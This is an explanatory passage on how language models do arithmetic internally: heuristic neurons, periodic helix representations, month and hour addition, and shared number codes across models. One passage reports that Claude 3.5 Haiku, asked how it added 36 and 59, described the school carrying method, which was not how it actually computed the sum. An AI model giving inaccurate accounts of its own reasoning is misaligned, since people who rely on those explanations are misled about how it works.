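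If a neuron's activation depends on only one of the two numbers, its output vector often carries information for later layers to use instead of promoting an answer. The researchers call these neurons indirect heuristics, and the neurons that promote answers direct heuristics.

### How a neuron gets its rule

Nikankin and colleagues looked at the activation patterns of important neurons and drew up a list of rule types from what they saw.

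| Rule type | When the neuron fires | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the answer, lies in an interval | Addition: answers from 240 to 270 |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a given remainder | Subtraction: answers divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | The digits fit a template | Addition: answers with a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal operands | Both numbers are the same | Subtraction: promotes 0 |
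| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Division: answers 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

A program then compared every important neuron with every rule. If a rule covers k prompts, the program takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and calculates

score = (prompts that appear in both sets) / k.

For direct heuristics, the method ranks prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by the score that its output vector gives to the correct answer. The neuron gets a heuristic's label if at least 60% of its strongest prompts fit that heuristic, and it can have several labels. For example, 7,936 of the 90,601 possible additions have answers from 240 to 270, so a neuron gets that label if at least 4,762 of its 7,936 strongest prompts are among them.

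The program labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. This figure is less impressive because the researchers wrote the rules after looking at the neurons the rules had to fit. The threshold of 0.6 is also much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to the range from 240 to 270 would score about 0.09 on that rule. An unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on the rule "the first number is even", so a modest preference for even numbers is enough for the label. The researchers had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they chose the threshold by estimating by hand how many labels would be wrong or missing at different values.

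A later experiment suggests that the neurons are more stable than their labels. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems, and found a core of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When Llama 3 8B got a calculation wrong as an equation but right in another format, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors, while copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. However, the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already becoming readable, so the copying may simply have transferred the finished answer.

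Naganna and colleagues applied the labelling method to these shared neurons and found that, averaged over the four operations, only 30.6% had exactly the same rule families in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between any two formats. A neuron can belong to several families, so a change in one score from 0.61 to 0.59 is enough to break an exact match. Even so, a written rule such as "fires for even answers" is at best an approximation, and its details depend on how the question is worded.

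### Removing neurons

The labels predict which neurons a calculation needs. In one test, Nikankin and colleagues set every neuron with a given label to zero and compared 100 prompts that fitted the rule with 100 that did not. For most rules, accuracy fell further on the prompts that fitted, dropping by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. Most answers therefore stayed correct when one rule's neurons were set to zero. The researchers explain that some neurons do not activate on many of the prompts their rule covers, and that each prompt fits several rules, so others can make up for the missing one.

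In a second test, they worked out which rules applied to each prompt's numbers and answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. This is the paper's best evidence that the labels capture something the model uses. But setting a neuron to zero removes all its effects, including any that its label leaves out. A stricter test would replace each neuron's activation with the value its rule predicts and check whether the model still gets the right answer.

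The rules explain the model's mistakes less well. Llama 3 8B answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications correctly. The researchers compared 50 prompts it got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the failed prompts, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that too few rules applied. However, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer on those prompts. This partly locates the problem but doesn't explain why the support is weaker for some prompts than for others.

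The two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, did far worse, getting 23% and 30% of additions right. Both got more than three quarters right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test on numbers below 100. Different prompts may account for some of the gap. Still, a model that used the digit method reliably should lose little accuracy when the numbers get a third digit, whereas a model that uses range rules needs new rules to cover new ranges.

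To see whether the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At the intermediate checkpoints, neurons that kept their rules to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of a separate mechanism that later faded. However, Pythia-6.9B does arithmetic poorly even after training, getting only 4% of subtractions right, so its history is weak evidence about how a more accurate model, such as Llama 3 8B, learned arithmetic.

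### How long the list of rules is

A collection of 3,200 rules takes up little space. The settings for ranges, remainders and digit patterns allow several thousand different rules, so 13 bits are enough to identify one. If each of the 3,200 neurons for addition has one rule, plus eight bits for how strongly it counts, the list takes 67,200 bits, or 8.4 kilobytes. By comparison, the table of answers to all 90,601 additions takes about 113 kilobytes at ten bits per answer, and the weights of those 3,200 neurons take about 79 megabytes.

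The list is about a thirteenth the size of the table and a tiny fraction of the size of the network. If it reproduced the model's answers, it would count as a short program, though about 67 times as long as the 1,000-bit digit method. It is unknown whether the list would do so. A label can be wrong about up to 40% of a neuron's strongest prompts, and 9% of the neurons have no label. Corrections could make the list much longer.

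The list of rules might also have a shorter description. An electronic adder consists of logic gates, each of which combines a few bits by a simple rule. Someone who examined the gates one by one would record hundreds of local rules but no overall procedure. Yet a short program can print the wiring diagram of an adder for numbers of any length, so the program is a compact description of the whole adder. Complexity theorists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can generate every circuit in it.

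A network's long list of rules could also have a short description. A hundred neurons that each handle one pair of final digits need a hundred entries in a list, but one line of code can generate them all: "for digits a and b, promote answers that end in the last digit of a + b". A division neuron that promotes 1, 2, 7 and 8 fits no obvious pattern and would probably need its own entry. Labelling neurons one at a time can identify the entries but can't show whether a short program would generate them.

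There is also a mathematical reason to expect partial rules even in a network that adds perfectly. Suppose that a neuron receives a contribution g(a) from the first number and h(b) from the second, and fires when g(a) + h(b) exceeds a threshold t. To detect sums equal to 5, it has to fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so

g(1) + h(4) > t and g(2) + h(3) > t.

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping gives

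[g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)] > 2t.

A neuron that adds a contribution from each number and fires when the total exceeds a threshold t can't detect one exact sum. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. Those two pairs use the same four contributions, so at least one of their totals must exceed t. The network therefore has to combine several imprecise neurons. This argument applies to the simple MLPs in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but not directly to Llama 3, whose neurons multiply two such totals together.

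### Two paths for 36 + 59

Range and remainder rules can together form a complete algorithm for addition. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in each digit. So one can add two numbers by finding ten consecutive numbers that must include the answer, working out the answer's last digit, and choosing the number in that range that ends in it. This works for every sum without carrying between columns, unlike the method taught in school. The algorithm is short if estimating the sum and finding the last digit count as primitive operations.

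Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, appears to add using something close to a collection of rules. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied it through a replacement model, which replaces the MLP neurons with 30 million learned units called features. Features fire rarely, and many have a recognisable meaning. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path combines "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". A second path combines a final 6 and a final 9 into "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

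The rough path has to be accurate to within 5. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85 instead. A model that followed this procedure with an unreliable estimate would therefore tend to be wrong by exactly 10, with the last digit correct, and researchers can check this prediction.

Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but it gave 91. The paths can be separated, but the two-line procedure doesn't predict every effect of disturbing them.

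When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not how it had computed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic through a separate process.

The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also fired in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token to predict was the year. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Because the same component works in sums, citations and tables of measurements, a description of the model would have to define it only once, like a subroutine. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B, where the shared component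 represents numbers with periodic functions.

These results come from selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. They also group the features by hand, so the description depends partly on human judgement.

### Digits as the building blocks

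Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked at the same kind of neurons in Llama 3 8B and described them as adding digit by digit. They searched for neurons whose activations distinguish between different calculations in one digit column. For instance, a neuron belongs to the units group if it behaves similarly for 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, which both have 7 + 1 in the units column.

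One test of the groups swapped activations between two sums. For example, while the model computed 347 + 231 = 578, the units group's activations were replaced with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the units group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. Over 200 such pairs of additions, swapping the units group produced the predicted answer 51% of the time. The rate was 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. Changes to the wrong digit were much less common, so the groups are fairly specific, but the swap failed about half the time for the units and two-thirds of the time for the tens.

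Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons are fragments of these digit groups. A neuron for even answers depends only on the last digit, and they found one in the units group. A neuron for answers from 900 to 999 depends only on the first digit, and they found one in the hundreds group. This explains rules that depend on a single digit well, but other rules badly. Of the remainders on Nikankin and colleagues' list, only those for division by 2 and by 5 depend on the last digit alone. Llama 3 8B also has a multiplication neuron for multiples of 13, and divisibility by 13 depends on all of a number's digits.

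The digit description is also incomplete. The three groups together contain about 60% of the neurons in each layer studied, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The main experiments used only sums without carries. When the researchers swapped in a units calculation that should have produced a carry, the last digit changed but the tens digit usually did not increase by one. Whatever handles carries is therefore mostly outside the units group. A procedure that adds each column without carrying gets many sums wrong, while Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions right.

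A transformer can learn an orderly procedure for addition rather than a loose collection of rules. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) examines 44 small transformers trained on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The models trained only on addition converged on the same highly accurate algorithm. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, learned arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text, and it receives 347 as one token, which makes the digits harder to separate. Nikankin and colleagues note that studying models that read one digit at a time might lead to different conclusions.

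The case for shortcuts looks stronger in multiplication. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* reports that models quickly learn the first and last digits of a product and struggle with those in the middle. The digits they learn quickly are the ones that can be guessed well from fewer input digits. The last digit of a product, for example, depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The paper concludes that models learn increasingly complicated shortcuts instead of the multiplication algorithm. The order of learning alone does not prove this, since a network slowly learning the full algorithm might also master the easiest digits first.

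### A collection of rules for Othello

Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, is a similar case. It reads a sequence of moves in the board game Othello and predicts which moves are legal next. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. Researchers who analyzed the model in 2024 concluded that it probably uses many independent local rules, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a single succinct algorithm.

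Some of those rules can clearly be generated from a short description. Neurons in three of the later layers almost perfectly detect about 75% of the 1,036 arrangements of pieces that can make a move legal. The one-sentence rule for legal moves generates all 1,036, and a short loop could print them, although they look like a large collection of special cases when written out one at a time.

The network also computes whose piece is on each square, but its rules for this are less exact. A person would replay the game from the start, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. When a player moves to square A4 and the next two squares in that row are occupied, one early rule marks those two squares and the one after them as the opponent's, even if one of the two holds the player's own piece. Later layers usually correct the mistake. About once in 10,000 predictions,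 the network's first choice is still an illegal move. The rules of Othello describe the task briefly and exactly, but a description of this network would also have to include the rules that make mistakes and the corrections that follow.

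## Addition in language models described with periodic functions

A rule such as "the answer is even" picks out every second number, and "the answer ends in 6" picks out every tenth. Sines and cosines also repeat at regular intervals, so a neuron that seems to follow such a rule might equally well respond to a wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark used waves to describe addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B as a four-step procedure, whereas Nikankin and colleagues had arrived at thousands of rules.

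### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on single numbers up to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. They then applied a Fourier transform and saw peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, meaning that the activations tended to repeat at those intervals. The peak at period 2 was fragile, since it appeared when they analysed 360 numbers and vanished when they analysed 361. From 0 to 99 the activations also had a component that grew almost in a straight line with the number. Something that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, so they modelled the vector for a number a as

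helix(a) = C · B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number a. C is a matrix that assigns each value a direction in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair, or Fourier feature, gives the number's position on a circle. For example, 2, 12 and 22 are all at 72 degrees on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark included period 100 because it was also prominent and because people write numbers in base 10. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine values vary.

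To find C, they reduced the activations to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and then used linear regression. They then used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, which a close fit alone wouldn't show. They gave GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with helix(a) for the right number, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. They compared the helix with the real activation, with its nine leading PCA components, with the circles alone, and with a polynomial in a that also had nine terms. The table gives each method's average rise at its best layer, as a percentage of the rise that the real activation produced. A figure above 100% means that the substitute raised the logit more than the real activation did.

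| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix came closest to the real activation. PCA is a demanding comparison because it copies nine values from the real activation, while the helix uses only the number. The polynomial did much worse with the same number of terms, so the helix's repeating shape matters.

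A flexible enough formula can fit any data, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix after putting the numbers in random order. Patching in that helix had no meaningful effect. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and it still beat PCA.

The helix did worse than PCA on three of the five other tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The last result is surprising because the model only has to repeat a. So GPT-J's representation of a number seems to contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

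### Four steps from two numbers to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had first described in small networks trained on modular addition. It has four steps:

1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into helix(a + b).
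4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The third step is like turning the hand of a clock. In the sum 18 + 4, 18 is at 288 degrees on the circle with period 10, and 4 is at 144 degrees. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 22. The other circles work the same way.

Patching gives evidence that different components do different parts of the addition. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had about 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark classified 11 of these 20 as carrying the helices for a and b, five as writing the helix for the sum to the output, and four as doing some of both. At some layers, patching in the nine values of helix(a + b) restored the answer better than patching in 27 PCA components.

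About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) were enough to complete 80% of the prompts correctly when the rest were held at their averages. For each of these neurons, the researchers also fitted a formula with periodic functions of a, b and a + b to its preactivation, the input to its activation function. Replacing the real preactivations with the fitted values kept roughly 75% of the performance.

The largest gap is in the third step. To combine two angles using only their sines and cosines, a network needs an identity such as

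cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which involves multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does something of this kind but could not isolate the calculation. They showed which layers the helix for the sum appears in, without showing how the layers produce it. The account is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where helix(a + b) had less effect on the answer. They think it likely that this model uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its neurons multiply two totals together.

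A model could add numbers by placing them on a line and adding lengths, but small errors would change the answer more easily than with circles, because neighbouring numbers are closer together on a line that holds a hundred numbers than on a circle with period 2 or 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the line method with GPT-J's own representations. They fitted a line that matched the representations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), added pairs of points along it and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

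### Scoring the candidates for 18 + 4

The fourth step has to turn positions on circles into a score for every possible answer. In a simplified version, each candidate k gets points for how close it is to 22 on each of the four circles:

score(k) = the sum of cos(2π(k − 22)/T) over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
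| 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 24 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 27 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 122 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short periods clearly rule out 23 but do not distinguish 22 from 32. Only the circle with period 100 separates those two, by 0.19, and a small error there would change the answer to 32 or 12. GPT-J makes this kind of mistake. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time.

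Forgetting to carry could also make an answer 10 too low. If that were the cause, GPT-J would make this mistake more often when the last digits of the two numbers add up to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that it did not. They attribute the errors to the final step, in which the model reads the answer from the helix, and the excess of low answers to a general bias in the logits towards smaller numbers. However, a model that combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to, would make the same mistakes whether or not it used periodic functions.

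The formula also gives 22 and 122 the same score, because they coincide on all four circles. The straight part of the helix could separate them, and so could a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of GPT-J's neurons raise and lower answers' scores with a period of about 200, which would separate 22 from 122.

### Months, weekdays and hours

Llama 3.1 8B represents months and weekdays on circles, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it adds ordinary numbers instead of calculating with these circles. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model doesn't go halfway round a circle of twelve months. It adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and later layers turn the resulting 14 into February.

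Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes also suggest that it does not add months by moving around a circle of twelve, where going from December to January is a step like any other. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was more. On questions about hours, accuracy fell from 100% to 61% when the sum passed the end of the cycle.

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the addition happens. This method learns a small set of directions in the residual stream such that swapping the activations along them between two prompts changes the answer as a proposed algorithm predicts. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month, day or hour separately from the number to add, with an interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps that succeed) of 93% or more. After that MLP, they could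 no longer swap the two inputs separately in a clean way, but they could swap the result of the addition.

The researchers then patched results from one task into another. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce February, and patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14. The first kind of patch worked at least 40% of the time for each of the three cyclic tasks. The second kind, for months, produced the ordinary sum more than 60% of the time and never produced the name of a month. When the model had wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

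These percentages for patches into addition count 114 as a success if the correct sum is 14, because the patch often also raised the probability of the sum plus 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it works with months. The scoring formula has the same ambiguity between 22 and 122.

The circle of months is present at the month's token in every part of the network the researchers examined. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had produced the sum. The circle is therefore a poor guide to the algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B also does badly when asked directly for (a + b) mod 12, the calculation that someone who saw only the circle would expect it to perform.

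Feucht and colleagues found circles in layer 18, with periods that match the decimal system. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that read a value from an activation, to recover the sine and cosine of the sum on addition prompts. The probes worked best for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the shorter periods also appeared as circles in the other three tasks. To test whether the model uses these features, they moved the activation to the position of a different sum on each circle. This shifted the answers as predicted on average, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius. Results also varied between prompts, as steering "seven months after January" worked for most targets while steering "three months after January" mostly failed. Enlarging the circles this much takes the activations far outside their usual range, and the failure of smaller changes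 suggests that the model also represents the sum in some other form.

### The same 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors point most strongly along the directions that control the sum. They chose a cut-off by eye and kept 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. All the neurons that passed the same cut-off for months, weekdays and hours were among those 28, except one for hours. The table gives the model's accuracy when they set only neurons in layer 18 to zero.

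| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 92% | 90% | 41% |

These 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to addition, although the model still needs the layers before and after it to bring in the numbers and read out the answer. With only these neurons left in the layer, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the cut-off probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

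The neurons fall into six clusters. Each cluster becomes active at regular intervals as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. Each neuron's output vector has a direction on that circle, and its activation sets the vector's length. The vectors in a cluster add up to one that points at the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the clusters for 2, 5, 10 and 20 all point roughly at 22, while the other two are almost inactive. The period of 20 is useful here because 22 and 32 are half a turn apart on its circle. Adding this period to the scoring formula widens the gap between their scores from 0.19 to 2.19.

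Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity. The formula predicts this shift, since removing its period-2 term reduces the lead of 22 over 23 from 2.88 to 0.88.

The neurons may also explain how a network multiplies sines and cosines, a question that Kantamneni and Tegmark left open. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B multiplies two totals, called the gate and the up projection. In the hours task, for 17 of the 28 neurons, one total depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that this split lets the neurons form products such as cos x cos y. In plain addition, both totals depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the split cannot be the whole explanation.

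Weekdays fit the account least well. Patching worked consistently only if Monday was numbered 5, and steering worked best if Saturday was numbered 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also did not study how it turns 14 into February, or whether it subtracts in the same way.

### One neuron described in two ways

A neuron that looks like a remainder rule can be one component of a wave. Let s be the sum and k a candidate answer. The term for period 5 in the scoring formula splits into two products:

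cos(2π(k − s)/5) = cos(2πs/5) · cos(2πk/5) + sin(2πs/5) · sin(2πk/5).

In each product, one factor depends only on the sum and the other only on the candidate. A neuron has the same structure, because its activation depends on the prompt and its output vector gives each candidate a fixed score. One idealised neuron could therefore supply the cosine product and another the sine product.

The cosine neuron's activation is 1 when the sum is divisible by 5, 0.31 when the remainder is 1 or 4, and −0.81 when the remainder is 2 or 3. Its output vector scores the candidate answers in the same pattern. Nikankin and colleagues' method would therefore label it "answers divisible by 5" with a perfect score.

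The label "divisible by 5" is accurate, but it omits that the neuron also helps to select 22, which is not divisible by 5, as the answer to 18 + 4. Dividing 22 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, so the activation is −0.81. The output vector also gives 22 a score of −0.81, and multiplying the two raises 22 by 0.65. The neuron raises 23 by the same amount, because a remainder of 3 gets the same score. The sine neuron then adds 0.35 to 22 and subtracts 0.35 from 23, which brings their totals to 1 and 0.31 after rounding, as in the table of candidates.

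For period 2, a wave and a rule are nearly the same description, because a wave that alternates between 1 and −1 separates even numbers from odd ones. But one of the two parity neurons in Llama 3.1 8B responds when both inputs are even and not when both are odd, although the sum is even in both cases. A rule about the inputs therefore describes that neuron better than a pure wave in the sum.

Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers, including the sharp rule "ends in 2", can be written as a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, so a description in waves proves little by itself. It is a substantive claim only if it means that a few smooth waves are enough. Feucht and colleagues trained probes only for whole-number periods, so they would not have detected waves with periods of 10/3 or 5/2, which a sharp rule about the last digit requires.

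The two accounts differ more clearly for neurons that respond to a range of answers, such as the Llama 3 8B neuron for subtractions with answers from 150 to 180. A wave with period 100 that peaked at 165 would peak again at 65, whereas a range rule would not, so the neuron's activations on smaller answers could show which account fits. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some important neurons in Llama 3 8B have patterns unlike those they saw in GPT-J.

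Describing each neuron separately with waves takes a lot of space. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has 27 adjustable values per neuron, so 4,587 neurons need about 124,000 values. At eight bits each, that is 124 kilobytes, over twelve times the size of a table of all 10,000 answers. Describing the circles instead takes only a few lines, which give four periods, a rule for turning and a rule for scoring. Those lines also predict facts that a list of separate rules would have to record one by one, such as which neurons write to the same circle. Connecting this description to the network still requires the matrix C, which for GPT-J contains 36,864 numbers at a single layer, or about 74 kilobytes at two bytes each.

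The waves show that some of the rules on the list belong together, which labelling neurons separately could not show, but they don't show that all of them do. The rule labels loosely fit 91% of the important neurons, and the waves recover about three quarters of the neurons' performance in a different model, so part of the computation may be periodic and the rest a collection of special cases.

### Whether different models share these codes

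A vocabulary of circles is more useful if it applies to many models, because researchers then have to define it only once. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found periodic peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a body of text. The count involves no model, so a peak alone is not evidence of a mechanism for arithmetic.

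Fu and colleagues proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read off a number's remainder. For period 10, the construction in their proof gives each number the value A × (its last digit) + B × (the digits before it). If A is 1 and B is 0, numbers with the same last digit share a value, and a probe can separate the ten groups. If A and B are both 1, then 47, 38 and 29 all get the value 11, and no probe can tell their last digits apart. The peak at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on A.

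Trained networks can also have periodic peaks without a code that linear probes can read. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text, and scored the probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Probes for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer. On an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, they scored no better than chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger. Fu and colleagues also trained a transformer on text in which every number was replaced with one drawn at random according to the usual frequencies. The peaks remained, but the probes fell to chance. The readable code therefore depends on how numbers occur alongside words and other numbers, as well as on the network's design.

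Training on addition can also produce the periodic code, depending on how the numbers are split into tokens. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, they found almost perfect codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Each output token in these sums is a total that wraps around at 1,000, so the task itself is periodic. With sums below 1,000, where every number is a single token, the codes varied with the training method and random seed, and probes for the remainders stayed near chance. The periods also changed with the number base, and models trained in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

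Existing language models often encode numbers precisely. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe from sines and cosines and tested it on numbers it had not seen in training. The probe identified numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tried, and never succeeded on random vectors or shuffled embeddings. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly resemble waves. That model still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so a model can add well without wave-like embeddings, though it might form waves in later layers.

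In a small Llama 3 model, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers to fit the pattern, and the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment was small, but the pattern from the other numbers was enough to improve the model's arithmetic.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim for a common code in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. Across eight models from the same three families, the 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were identical, although they chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. Probes trained on one layer of a small Llama model also worked on most of its other layers. They lacked the hardware to test models with more than 30 billion parameters, so they left out OLMo 2 32B, the known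 exception. They also corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors in some models by moving activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. They had to supply that answer, so the test shows that later layers can use such a pattern, but not that its absence caused the errors.

Periodic functions describe arithmetic less well in Gemma 4 12B, a newer model that accepts text and images, than in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied addition and subtraction in Gemma. They found 22 directions in a late layer that largely control the answer, and ranked them by how closely they matched waves. The 11 closest matches recovered 23% of the effect of all 22, compared with about 84% for the 11 closest matches in Llama. Steering along the waves made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of attempts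 in Llama but only about 5% in Gemma, which is no better than chance.

Gemma does have another kind of common code for text and images. The directions that control the answer to a typed sum had only 53% of their usual effect when Juan and colleagues used them on the same kind of sum in an image. After one rotation and one change of scale, the effect rose to 91%. Gemma therefore keeps the same relations between numbers for both forms of input but represents them along different directions, so a description of one can cover the other with a short addition that specifies the rotation and the change of scale.

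Thirteen of the 22 directions have no direct influence on which digit Gemma writes next, but they do distinguish the numbers. Juan and colleagues took pairs such as 52 and 57 and swapped only those 13 directions. Gemma still wrote the 5, and its top prediction for the following digit changed to match the swapped number 78% of the time. They reproduced the main results in another model, Ministral 3 14B. Unlike Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so it has to store the remaining digits while it writes the earlier ones. That difference might also explain why waves matter less in Gemma, but the two models differ in many other ways that could be the cause.

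## Counting characters on a curved line in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a language model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A programmer would need only three steps:

1. Count the characters since the last line break.
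2. Subtract the count from the line width to get the number of characters remaining.
3. Start a new line if the next word is longer than that.

In the paper's main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes up 10 characters, including its space and full stop. Only 8 remain, so the line should break, and Claude gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

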